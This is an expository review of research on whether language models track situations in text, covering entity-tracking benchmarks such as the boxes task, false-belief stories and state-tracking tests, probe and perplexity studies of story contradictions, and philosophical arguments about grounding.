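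For the second property, *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (McClelland, Hill and colleagues, 2020) gives a pair of stories. In one, John leaves beer in a cooler, someone takes the beer out while he is playing volleyball, and when he opens the cooler the beer is gone. In the other, the person takes the ice instead, and the beer is warm. The change is only one word, but a model might get from "ice" to "warm" by association. Association is harder to rely on if both versions contain the same words in different roles, as when Anna takes out the key and leaves the coin, or takes out the coin and leaves the key.

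McClelland and colleagues also give an example of an unstated consequence, in which John spreads jam on bread with a knife that had been dipped in poison. Readers infer that the bread is now poisonous, but a model could predict a death without that inference, because stories that mention poison often include one. To check for this, a control story could leave the poisoned knife in a drawer and have John use a clean one. Expectations can also override a text, as they did in the network of Frank and colleagues. It had never been given a sentence about playing with the dog indoors, which is unusual in its world, and it misinterpreted the first part of 75% of such sentences.

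Updating has a simple behavioural test. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* uses 192 passages about a character who has moved an object. A model passes if it gives the object's final location a higher probability than its starting one. A passage can mention the old location again after the move, as Anna's story does when she closes the box, to rule out a preference for the most recently mentioned place. A model could still correctly answer "pocket" by finding the last sentence about the key. Asking whether the key is indoors or outdoors is a stricter test, because the answer depends on Anna's later walk into the garden. None of these tests shows whether the model updated the location while reading or worked it out only when asked.

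Contradictions in a language model's output are stronger evidence against a situation model than compatible answers are for one. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model's text that says Arthur doesn't own a dog and then that the dog is brown. Compatible answers could come from separate look-ups in a consistent text, which will usually agree. Researchers should at least ask the questions in separate conversations, so that the model can't copy from its own earlier answers.

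Causal use is the only one of the six that requires access to the model's internal activity. A probe may find a fact in a hidden state even if the model doesn't use that fact to answer, so researchers need to change the state and see whether the answers change. If they edit the state to represent the box as empty and the model then says "empty", the edit may only have made that word more likely. The evidence for a situation model would be stronger if the model also predicted that nothing rattles when Anna's brother shakes the box.

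A strategy that passed well-controlled versions of all six tests would have to track the key, the box and Anna in some form. Whether it was still text-only would depend on what counts as representing a situation.

### What counts as representing a situation

McClelland and colleagues define a situation as a set of entities, their properties and relations, and how these change. The entities can be fictional. Understanding a situation means constructing a representation of these elements and of what results, though the representation may be incomplete or wrong. The definition does not require eyes or hands, so a text-trained model could in principle satisfy it.

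The same paper argues that models trained only on language are still limited, partly because they cannot use anything outside a fixed span of text. That limit matters much less now that a context window can hold a long book. The paper also argues that experience of the world helps a network generalise. In one experiment, an agent in a simulated room learned to lift 20 objects but to put only 10 of them in a particular place. It could then put the other 10 there on command with over 90% accuracy, while systems with a poorer view of the room generalised significantly worse. This is evidence that rich experience helps, but it doesn't show that text is insufficient.

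Mahowald and colleagues, like Casto and colleagues, base their doubts on the division of labour in the human brain. They distinguish formal competence, or getting the language right, from functional competence, or using language in the world, which includes keeping track of situations. They note that the brain regions that integrate meaning over longer stretches also do so for stories without words, and suggest that language models will also need separate mechanisms for the two kinds of competence.

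The argument is an analogy with the brain. They accept that a system organised differently could behave in the same way, that language carries a great deal of information about the world, and that specialised parts might emerge in training without anyone designing them. They also cite some evidence that models update their representations as a situation changes. Their position gives a reason to expect situation tracking to lag behind grammar, but not to think it impossible.

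Some disagreements are about how much a representation must be able to do. Mitchell uses a scale proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, illustrated with models of the solar system. A look-up table stores fixed answers. A map shows where the planets are, and an orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts, shows where they will be later. A simulator can also show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell places situation models at about the level of the orrery, because they track changes in a story without representing the causes at work in the wider world. That seems too low for human readers, who use causal knowledge to work out what a poisoned knife does to bread. A language model might follow Anna's key correctly but fail when asked what would have happened if the box had been locked.

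Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) raise a more basic objection with a thought experiment, recounted in Williams (2025), *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages by underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, until it can cut in and impersonate one of the speakers. It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the word with one. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text is in the same position and cannot learn what words mean.

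One reply is that the octopus has indirect contact with coconuts, because people tend to use the word when coconuts are around. Williams doubts that this is enough, since people constantly talk about things that are absent, imaginary or in the past. Another reply concerns situation models. If an islander reports having three coconuts and giving two away, the octopus might represent that one is left, even if it has no idea what a coconut is. Readers of Anna's story have had no contact with her key either, because it doesn't exist. So the objection may be right about the meaning of words and still leave open whether a model tracks the state of a story.

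A sceptic can answer that the octopus is only tracking relations between symbols. Williams considers what would make an internal structure represent something beyond the text. On the account he examines, the relations between internal states must mirror the relations between the things represented, as links between certain cells in a rat's brain mirror the distances between places. Mirroring alone is too easy to find, so the system must also exploit it, and this involves two conditions:

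- **Causal sensitivity.** The system's processing must respond to the internal relations. Neurons might differ slightly in colour in a pattern that matches something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to their colour.
- **Success relevance.** The match must help to explain why the system succeeds at its task. Distances in a frog's neural activity might happen to match distances between asteroids, but this wouldn't help the frog to catch flies.

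There is some evidence of causal sensitivity. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who extracted the vector that a model added when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding this vector to the model's state for another country often moved the model towards that country's capital, but had no effect in 37% of cases.

Success relevance is harder to establish, because text statistics also mirror the world. A model whose states for colour words are arranged like the colours themselves might only be exploiting the way people use those words. Williams proposes testing cases where word use doesn't match the world. For example, texts probably pair Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could push a model's internal states towards the real pattern of capitals or towards the pattern of word use, and see which improves its performance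 more. Chen and colleagues (2023) did part of this test. They pushed two models' states away from a city's true coordinates, and the models became worse at naming its country. But they did not make the matching change for word statistics, so their result doesn't rule out the text-only explanation.

For Williams, what counts as better performance depends on how a model was trained. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people hadn't heard, "Warsaw" would still be the right output for a model trained only to predict text, but the wrong one for a model that human raters had trained to give true answers. Awkwardly, two models with identical weights could then be performing different tasks, and so perhaps representing different things, because they were trained differently. The problem is smaller for stories, where the most likely continuation is usually one that is true in the story.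 If a box in the story is empty, training on prediction alone already favours outputs consistent with that.

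## Asking models where things are and who moved them

A direct way to test for updating is to give a model a text in which objects move and ask where they end up. Kim and Schuster (2023) designed the best-known task of this kind in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, and later researchers have mostly built on it or challenged it.

### Seven boxes

The text describes the contents of seven boxes, each with room for three objects. It then gives up to twelve instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. The model then completes a sentence such as "Box 2 contains". Suppose Box 1 starts with a book and Box 2 with an apple, and the instructions are to move the book into Box 2 and put a bell into Box 4. The model's answer counts as correct only if it lists the apple and the book, in either order, and nothing else.

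Kim and Schuster took four precautions against guessing. They chose objects that could plausibly go in any box, so knowing where things usually belong didn't help. They left out instructions to empty a box, because a model could answer "nothing" from that sentence alone. The starting object counts across the boxes never matched those in the prompt's two worked examples, so a model could not copy an answer and swap the nouns. In one version, they also changed the vocabulary between the examples and the test, so that a car in Box 1 became a furby in Container A, and the two shared only the words "the" and "into".

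The researchers grouped the scores by how many instructions had affected the box, because a model can describe an untouched box by copying the opening lines. They had found that such easy cases accounted for most of the success in an earlier study. They compared the models with a fairly strong guessing method, which picked up to three objects from those mentioned in the same clause as the box.

GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), mostly repeated a box's initial contents regardless of later changes. Two versions of Google's Flan-T5 did the same. Only text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, consistently did better than guessing. Its accuracy fell with each additional change, but after seven changes it still listed a box's contents correctly more than a quarter of the time. Changing the vocabulary lowered its scores only slightly.

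Kim and Schuster did not test people. They accepted that few people, if any, could keep track of seven boxes after a single reading, but they found the task easy themselves when they could look back at the text, as a transformer can. Correct answers don't show how a model reached them. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) investigates this by looking inside models.

### Does training on code help?

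Kim and Schuster compared six OpenAI models to find out why GPT-3.5 succeeded. The three trained mainly on ordinary text all did badly, including two that OpenAI had trained further on human demonstrations. The other three had also been trained on large amounts of computer code, and all of them did better, even one with no training on human feedback. Training on code may help a model learn to track changes, because the value of a variable depends on every earlier line that changed it. But OpenAI had published little about these models, so they may have differed in other ways.

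Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, repeated the comparison with open models, pairing each general model with a version that its developer had trained further on code. The table shows the percentage of boxes each model described correctly, by the number of instructions that had affected the box.

| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
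|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 41 | 18 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Code Llama 7B | 91 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 77 | 25 | 16 | 13 |
| Code Llama 13B | 96 | 61 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama 2 70B | 99 | 72 | 44 | 31 |
| Code Llama 70B | 99 | 77 | 54 | 47 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 72 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 97 | 58 | 34 | 24 |

Extra code training made a large difference to the 13-billion-parameter Llama model and to DeepSeek, and a smaller one to the largest Llama model. The smallest Code Llama still did no better than guessing once a box's contents had changed. Its small size may be part of the reason, and so may the amount of code it was trained on. DeepSeek-Coder, which is the same size, was trained on two trillion tokens of code, four times as many as Code Llama.

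These results support a weaker claim than the 2023 ones did. Extra code training helps, but a large general model can do part of the task without it. Llama 2 70B, which had no extra code training, described 72% of boxes correctly after one change, far above guessing. The code versions also had more training overall. Kim and colleagues had no Llama model trained on 500 billion extra tokens of prose to compare with Code Llama, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from code in particular. Extra training on mathematics brought no consistent benefit, although some of the mathematical datasets were far smaller than the code ones.

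A model can also learn the task through further training. Kim and Schuster trained T5, a much smaller model pretrained mainly on text, on thousands of box descriptions, and it became nearly perfect on new ones. A copy that started with random weights and was trained on the same descriptions almost always answered that the box was empty. Pretraining had evidently helped T5 learn the task, even though T5 didn't show the ability until it was trained on the descriptions.

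### Stories about tidying a room

A list of numbered boxes reads more like a program than a story. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, wrote short narratives instead and gave the same kind of story to people and to models. In each one, a character tidies her room and moves small objects between a bag, a box, a basket and a drawer. The stories come in five levels of complexity:

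| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | One object goes into one place |
| 2 | One object moves between two places |
| 3 | Two objects move among three places |
| 4 | Three objects move among three places, with their moves interleaved |
| 5 | Four objects move among four places |

Forty-eight English speakers read stories from the first four levels, with up to 40 seconds for each story and 15 for the question. In half the trials they typed where an object was, and in the other half they chose between two answers. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50% on a task, which left 41 people for the typed answers and 43 for the choices.

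Typed answers were correct 87.2% of the time at the first level and 65.0% at the fourth. When people chose an answer instead of typing it, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 76.0%. Harder stories are also longer, so people might just have forgotten the objects that appeared early. To check this, Drożdż and Heilbron asked about different objects in stories of the same level. Whether an object appeared early or late made no reliable difference, but each extra level of complexity still cut the odds of a correct answer by about 40%.

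This is fairly good evidence that the number of things to track matters more than how recently the text mentioned them. It is weaker evidence about length itself, because the more complex stories were also longer. Padding a simple story with irrelevant sentences would better separate the effects of length and complexity. People also gave the wrong answer about one time in eight when a character had put one object in one place, which looks more like haste or inattention than a limit on their situation models.

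Drożdż and Heilbron mostly tested the models by comparing the probabilities they gave to two endings, one in which the character later picks the object up from the right place and one in which she picks it up from a wrong place. This method doesn't require the models to answer a question, and guessing would score 50%. Across the eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models that differ mainly in their number of parameters, accuracy rose steadily from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion. The researchers judged that the 410-million-parameter version already matched the human readers. OLMo 2, a newer open family, scored 88.5% with one billion parameters. Like people, these models did worse on more complex stories, although the drop shrank from 18 percentage points in the smallest OLMo 2 model to 7 in the 13-billion-parameter one.

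Two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, were close to perfect at every level and did much better than the human readers. The conditions were not equal, though, because the models had every word of the story available when they answered, while people were under time pressure and probably working from memory.

Models might also do well because they have learned that keys tend to be in drawers. To test this, Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with nonsense words, such as "gallel" for "wallet", or with things that nobody could put in a basket, such as a cathedral or justice. The models assigned these stories probabilities at least a hundred million times lower, but their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of their accuracy on the original stories. Associations between particular objects and places therefore can't explain the scores.

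### Finding the last mention

As with the key in Anna's pocket, a model could answer most of these questions by finding the last sentence that mentions the object and choosing the last place in that sentence. In one of the fourth-level stories, Mia puts a pen in a box, notices a coin in a drawer and moves the coin to a basket. There she finds a wallet, which she puts in the box with the pen. The rule correctly places the coin in the basket, and it gives the right answer for all 22 example stories that Drożdż and Heilbron print, at every level of complexity.

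Nonsense words don't prevent a model from using this rule, which works as well for a "gallel" as for a wallet. Asking about objects from different parts of the story doesn't prevent it either, because the rule depends on the last mention of each object, wherever it is. The drop in accuracy on complex stories is also consistent with the rule, because those stories have more sentences about other objects to confuse with the right one. At the two simplest levels, a model might succeed just by preferring words that have already appeared, since the right ending in the printed examples repeats more of the story's place names than the wrong one.

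None of this means the models used such a rule, because a correct record of every object would give the same answers. Drożdż and Heilbron introduce their work with an example much like Anna's box, but they always asked where an object was, never what a place contained. Their stories therefore do not test whether a model represents a box as empty.

The ordinary boxes task is somewhat harder to solve by looking up last mentions, because a model has to list everything in a box. To list the contents of Box 2, though, it could still find the last sentence that mentions each object and keep the objects which that sentence places in Box 2. Kim and Schuster ruled this out in one variant by adding an instruction to move the contents of one box to another without naming them. If the book is in Box 1 and the instruction is to move the contents of Box 1 to Box 3, the last sentence that mentions the book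 gives the wrong box, just as the last sentence that mentions Anna's key places it only in her pocket.

On this variant, text-davinci-003 still beat guessing after a few changes, which is some evidence that it did more than look up last mentions, but its advantage quickly disappeared as the changes accumulated. T5 also lost its near-perfect accuracy, even when trained on the new instruction. Almost all its mistakes were on boxes whose contents depended on that instruction, where looking up the last mention fails.

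### Who put the wine in the garage?

A situation model should record more than where things are. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Pamela Rivière, Cameron Jones and Sean Trott also asked models who had moved an object. They started from 192 false-belief stories, which test whether someone can track a character's mistaken belief. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the correct next word is "garage". In other versions, David watches Marta move the wine, so the correct word is "fridge".

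The passages vary the order in which the two places are mentioned. In some, Marta moves the wine out of the garage and into the fridge, and in others she moves it into the fridge from the garage. A model that picked the last place mentioned in the last sentence about the move would therefore be wrong half the time, although one that attended to the word "into" could still look up the right place.

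The researchers then added four factual questions to each passage, 768 in all. These covered where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in the first location, and who moved it to the second. They tested saved copies of each model from different points in its pretraining, so they could see the order in which the abilities appeared.

They concentrated on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which had done best on false beliefs. It learned to identify where the object was at the start and at the end, and who had moved it, generally before it improved on what characters believed, as one would expect if tracking beliefs depends on tracking facts. But it did not learn to identify who had put the object in its first location. Throughout training it tended to name Marta, who had only moved the wine, instead of David. Rewording the questions so that they differed only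 in the name of the place did not remove the bias.

This gap is odd because David's mistake about the wine makes sense only if he left it in the garage. Someone who represented the whole episode should find the question about David no harder than the one about Marta. One possible explanation, which the researchers did not test, is that models match the question's words to sentences in the passage. Two sentences mention both the wine and the garage, first when David stores the wine there and later when Marta takes it out. A model that favored the later sentence would answer "Marta" to both questions, which is right for who moved the wine but wrong for who first put it away.

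The OLMo 2 model also had trouble with questions about Marta's beliefs. Marta moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is, but when the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the garage. Of the other models tested, only a tiny Pythia model with 14 million parameters made the same error. The OLMo 2 model was also more likely to choose the garage for Marta when David had not seen the move, although what he saw doesn't affect what she knows. The word "thinks" seems partly responsible, apparently because it pushed the model towards the old location whether or not David had seen the move. On the original questions, averaged over pretraining, when David had missed the move, the model was right 67.5% of the time if the sentence said what he "thinks" and 29.5% if it said where he goes to look. When he had watched the move, it was right 50.3% of the time with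 "thinks" and 78.1% with where he goes to look.

Rivière and colleagues call the model's representation of the situation incoherent in some respects. That seems fair, although there is no human score for comparison.

### Why the studies disagree

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, could not track objects when judged by the boxes task. According to Drożdż and Heilbron, a model more than 400 times smaller tracks them as well as people do. Much of the contradiction comes from what each task requires. For the tidying stories, a model has to give one of two endings a higher probability, so it would be right half the time by chance. The boxes task requires a complete list in a set format, and Kim and colleagues found that smaller models often broke the format or skipped boxes. When they forced Llama 2 70B to keep to the format, its overall accuracy rose from about 55% to 62%.

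The form of the question has a large effect on accuracy, even when the stories stay the same. Drożdż and Heilbron tested OLMo 2 models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. When the models had to give a one-word answer, tuning raised accuracy by up to 52 percentage points. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of two endings, tuning brought no such gain, and the one-billion-parameter model dropped from 88.5% to 78.0%. They conclude that tuning helps a model express what it can already track. A direct question may therefore underestimate a small model's ability, while comparing two endings can overestimate it if one ending is more likely for some other reason.

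The results on code are harder to reconcile. Drożdż and Heilbron suggest that code might help mainly with the program-like format of the boxes task. They may be right, but they did not run the boxes task on Pythia, and the training data of both Pythia and OLMo 2 include some code. Testing the suggestion would require comparing two otherwise identical models, one trained with code and one without, on both kinds of text.

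Both 2026 studies tested OLMo 2 13B, so differences between models can't explain why its results were good in one and incoherent in the other. The model usually identified where an object was, but failed when Rivière and colleagues asked who had put it there. Drożdż and Heilbron didn't ask that question. A high score on locations is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks the rest of the situation.

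### Newer models and longer histories

Models have improved considerably since the boxes task. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could follow changes of state, especially if they wrote out their steps, while the previous generation of models often lost track after several changes. Short stories are now too easy for the better models, so researchers test them on longer histories and on facts that no single sentence states.

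Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *WMIP*, gave 18 models short texts in which three people gain, lose and pass on points. To say how many points one of them has at the end, a model has to combine every change that affected that person, not just use the last mention. In other texts, each change assigned somebody a new colour, status or location. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two models with near-perfect scores on the tidying stories, got all 90 of these direct assignments right but only 31 of 60 running totals after three to seven changes. It also got all 90 single-step sums right, so arithmetic alone doesn't explain the gap, but Hou and colleagues caution that the two kinds of text differ in other ways.

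In that test the models had room for little more than a number. When Hou and colleagues let them write out their steps, average accuracy across the 18 models rose from 31.7% to 88.0%, and Llama 3.3 70B got all 60 totals right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 went from 14 correct answers to 60. Most of its failures had come from hitting the length limit, so the low score was weak evidence about its ability to keep track. GPT-5.2 got 56 out of 60 even with its reasoning mode off and no room for steps.

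Writing out the steps changes what the test measures. A model that writes a line like "Leo now has 13 points" after each change records the state in the text and can look up the latest line when it needs the answer. A correct answer then shows that the model can update a written record one step at a time, but not that its hidden states represented the whole situation throughout.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, found a similar effect when they had 33 models follow four objects through a series of swaps. Thirteen of the models could run with or without reasoning (writing out their working before answering), and reasoning let 12 of them follow longer series, by a median factor of 4.6. When tracking failed, the models could still report the most recent swap and answer correctly if the text stated where everything was. They had lost the result of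 the earlier swaps but still had access to the words, as one would expect from a system with a good text representation and a poor record of the situation.

Reasoning does not fully remove the limit. *Grid-Bench* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave six models a grid of about 250 cells and a list of up to 64 changes, such as moving an object until it hits an obstacle, and asked for the complete final grid. The models could reason at length but not use tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the six, produced a perfect grid 95% of the time after one change and 13% of the time after 64. OpenAI has since released more capable models.

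That test is far stricter than any question about a story, because one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. After 16 changes, most of GPT-5.6 Sol's incorrect grids had errors in at most five cells, so it had kept track of nearly everything. After 64 changes, few of its incorrect grids were that close. All six models sometimes gave a correct grid for a longer list of changes but a wrong one for a shorter version of the same list. Xu and colleagues posed each list as a separate question, so a model could work through the longer list from the start without carrying over an error from the shorter one.

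## Whether models notice contradictions in stories

A question about an object's location shows the model which fact matters, but a contradiction in a story doesn't indicate which earlier fact it conflicts with. Human readers slow down when Mary, a vegetarian, orders a cheeseburger. Transformers don't slow down, so researchers check whether the model gives the sentence a lower probability, whether its hidden states differ, and whether it rates the story as less coherent when asked.

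### Twenty-five pairs of stories

*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest adaptation of the human experiments. It uses 25 pairs of short stories. Eighteen pairs came from a 2024 reading study by Rizzella and O'Brien, and most of those go back to Albrecht and O'Brien's 1993 work. The researchers wrote the other seven with help from Anthropic's Claude and revised them with feedback from psychologists.

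As in the human experiments, the two versions of a story contain the same critical sentence, such as Mary's order, and differ only in an earlier passage, such as the one about her diet. In 15 of the pairs, a character's behaviour conflicts with a trait, as Mary's does. In the other 10, an event conflicts with the setting, as when a family on holiday in the desert gets caught in a rainstorm. In the coherent version, the family is in the rainforest.

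The researchers tested six open models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, two of which write out reasoning before they answer. They first measured the perplexity of the critical sentence, which is the exponential of its average surprisal per token:

perplexity = exp((1/n) Σᵢ surprisal(tokenᵢ))

All six models gave the sentence a higher perplexity when it contradicted the story. The researchers also trained one probe to distinguish the two versions using the hidden state at the sentence's last token, and another using the hidden state at the end of the story. They put both versions of each story in the same set, either training or test. They then asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt. The percentages in the table show how often each measure distinguished the two versions, where guessing would score 50%.

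| Model | Probe at the contradiction | Probe at the story's end | Sentence perplexity | Mean rating, coherent | Mean rating, contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 88% | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 88% | 6.47 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 69% | 6.63 | 6.61 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 83% | 6.21 | 5.53 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B (reasoning) | 85% | 60% | 85% | 6.17 | 5.97 |
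| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 84% | 63% | 77% | 6.17 | 5.00 |

Hidden states at the contradiction separated the contradictory stories from the consistent ones well, but the ratings mostly did not. Only two models rated the contradictory stories at least a point lower on average. Asking for a true-or-false judgment instead of a rating didn't help. Reasoning helped Qwen3 8B only slightly, if at all, and the model sometimes flagged harmless details, such as a man named Bill doing extra exercise before and after his walks.

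The weak ratings are hard to interpret without human ratings of the same stories, which the researchers don't report. Vegetarians sometimes lapse and it sometimes rains in deserts, so a person might also give these stories a 5. The prompts may have added to the problem, because one of the three wordings of the coherence question asked about the story's "quality" but defined the scale in terms of coherence.

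When the researchers asked separately about quality, the largest gap between the versions was 0.39 points. This is even weaker evidence, because an unexpected event can make a story better.

### Violated settings and violated traits

Perplexity rose more when a story contradicted its setting than when it contradicted a character's trait, and probes were generally more accurate for setting contradictions. De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on general knowledge, such as that deserts are dry, than on what a story has established about a character. This would count against a situation model, because Mary's diet is a fact only within the story.

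The perplexity results give this suggestion less support than they seem to. In Llama 3.1 70B, on the 18 original pairs, a contradiction raised average perplexity from 6.3 to 11.7 for traits and from 16.0 to 31.3 for settings. The increase for settings is nearly three times as large in absolute terms, but the sentences about settings were harder to predict even in the coherent versions. Perplexity roughly doubled in both cases, so average surprisal rose by about the same amount. Across the six models, contradictions multiplied perplexity by 1.5 to 2.2 for traits and 1.5 to 2.1 for settings, and in two models the proportional increase was larger for traits. The difference in probe accuracy doesn't have this problem, but it is based on 15 pairs of one kind and ten of the other.

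The comparison with people is also weak. Human readers took an average of 1,968 milliseconds over the critical sentences about settings and 1,914 over those about traits, which is not a significant difference. But these averages don't show how much a contradiction slowed readers down in each kind of sentence, which the researchers did not test because they had too little data. People might therefore respond more strongly to violated settings too.

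### A vegetarian by mistake

A model could give the cheeseburger a low probability without detecting a contradiction in the story. To test for this, the researchers used "qualified" versions of the stories, a type O'Brien and colleagues introduced in 1998. In the qualified version of Mary's story, her friend Joan once overheard people at a party talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. The text still contains a lot about vegetarians and health food, but the cheeseburger no longer contradicts anything.

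The researchers trained probes on each pairing of the three versions and reported the accuracy at the best layer.

| Model | Coherent or contradictory | Contradictory or qualified | Coherent or qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 58% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 64% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 62% | 53% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 81% | 41% | 44% |
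| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 48% | 53% |

de Langis and colleagues point to the middle column. If the hidden states represented coherence, probes should separate contradictory stories from qualified ones almost as well as they separate them from coherent ones. Since they don't, the researchers suggest that the hidden states may represent how unexpected the event is, whether or not it is incoherent.

The last column doesn't fit that explanation. If the talk of vegetarians makes the cheeseburger as unexpected in the qualified story as in the contradictory one, a probe for unexpectedness should easily separate the qualified story from the coherent one, where a cheeseburger is no surprise. No model's probe got above 54%. Nor would both columns make sense if the hidden states represented contradiction instead. Coherent and qualified stories would then be hard to separate, as they are, but contradictory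 and qualified stories should be easy to separate, and the probes had trouble with those too.

The qualified stories might fall in between. People hesitated over them in 1998, although less than over plain contradictions, so a partial response would be human-like. But if the qualified stories fell exactly halfway, and each version's values followed a bell curve of the same width, we would expect an accuracy of about 76% in both comparisons for Llama 3.1 70B. The figures were 64% and 54%. A probe trained on a few dozen stories may not be accurate enough to detect a difference of the expected size.

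The small number of stories makes it hard to choose between these possibilities. Each comparison uses at most 50 stories, and guessing on 50 stories would usually give a score between about 36% and 64%. Every figure in the last two columns is within that range. Choosing the best of dozens of layers also tends to raise the scores, so even the 64% score is weak evidence that the largest Llama model separates contradictory stories from qualified ones. The models' failure to separate them is equally weak evidence that they don't represent the difference.

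A more informative test would run the qualified stories through the probe that already separates coherent stories from contradictory ones, to see which group it puts them in. The researchers also don't report the perplexity of the cheeseburger sentence in the qualified stories, which would show directly whether the models still assigned it a low probability.

Experiments with single sentences suggest that models can represent more than how unexpected an event is. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and meaningless events, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or yesterday. For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences between the models' hidden states to get a direction, then used it to classify new sentences. In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions classified sentences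 at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes far better.

The distinction between improbable and impossible events was the hardest for models to learn. *Shades of Zero* (2025) likewise found that it appeared late in one model's training. This distinction is also the closest to the one between an unexpected event and a contradiction. But general knowledge is enough to tell that fire won't chill a drink, whereas whether a cheeseburger contradicts Mary's story depends on whether Joan was right about her.

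### Why a fading signal may not be lost

By the end of the story, probe accuracy had fallen to between 60% and 82%. The models may lose track of the contradiction as they process more text, or they may not carry it forward to the final word because it rarely helps predict what comes next. They can still attend to the hidden states from the cheeseburger sentence if they are later asked whether the story is coherent. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility.

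They still see some support for a real loss because Llama 3.1 70B had both the best probe results at the end and the best ratings. The other models don't follow the pattern closely. Qwen2.5 72B had the same 82% accuracy at the end, but its ratings of the two versions differed by only about 0.7 points. Qwen3 8B had a lower accuracy at the end, 63%, but a larger difference in ratings, about 1.2 points.

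The end of the story may also be the wrong place to probe, because the model has not yet received the question. Probing the token just before the rating would show whether the information had reached the position where the model computes the rating. Researchers could also block attention to the cheeseburger sentence while the model answers. If the rating stayed the same, the model was probably not using the hidden states from that sentence.

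### Word association

Perplexity and surprisal can rise at a contradiction simply because the critical words fit the vocabulary of the coherent version better. "Rainstorm" shares "rain" with "rainforest" but not with "desert". Saying that Mary ignores nutrition may make words for fast food more likely through association alone. A model with no representation of Mary could then assign "cheeseburger" a lower surprisal in the coherent version.

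Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, measured how much association matters in three German models with 176 million, 876 million and 13 billion parameters. One set of stories, given here in English, separates it from what makes sense:

| Story beginning | Continuation | Associated with "menu"? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John entered the restaurant. | Before long, he opened the menu. | yes | yes |
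| John left the restaurant. | Before long, he opened the menu. | yes | no |
| John entered the apartment. | Before long, he opened the menu. | no | no |

The first two stories contain almost the same words, but John is in a different place when he opens the menu. The largest model gave "menu" a noticeably higher surprisal when he had left the restaurant. The difference was smaller in the middle-sized model and almost absent in the smallest, whose predictions depended on word associations rather than on John's location.

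In another experiment, each sentence described someone either sharpening or eating an axe, and also mentioned either stacking wood or watching a film. All three models were sensitive to association, since mentioning the wood tended to make "axe" less surprising, even when the person was eating it.

Associations affect people too. Krieger and colleagues compared surprisal with recordings of electrical activity in the brain. An early brain response to "menu" was the same whether John had entered or left the restaurant, but a later one differed. Still, the results show that a difference in surprisal between two stories is poor evidence of a situation model unless both stories contain the same associations. Mary's story could meet this standard if both versions included a vegetarian and a junk-food lover, with only the names swapped.

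### The word "again"

Dutch experiments on coherence illusions, in which a text seems to make sense because a new word matches something irrelevant that came earlier, come close to that standard. In *When Context Misleads*, Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave ten models short texts about a woman named Megan, who eats one piece of fruit but not another. The next morning she "again" eats an apple, which makes sense only if she ate an apple before.

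| Megan ate | Megan did not eat | Does "again" make sense? | Surprisal of "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow apple | a green apple | yes | lowest |
| a yellow apple | a green pear | yes | second lowest |
| a yellow pear | a green apple | no | second highest |
| a yellow pear | a green pear | no | highest |

The two incoherent texts show the illusion. Megan eats no apple in either, but the models gave "apple" a higher probability when the text had mentioned an apple she left. Human readers' eye movements show a similar effect. In models, one likely cause is a general tendency to give higher probabilities to words that have already appeared.

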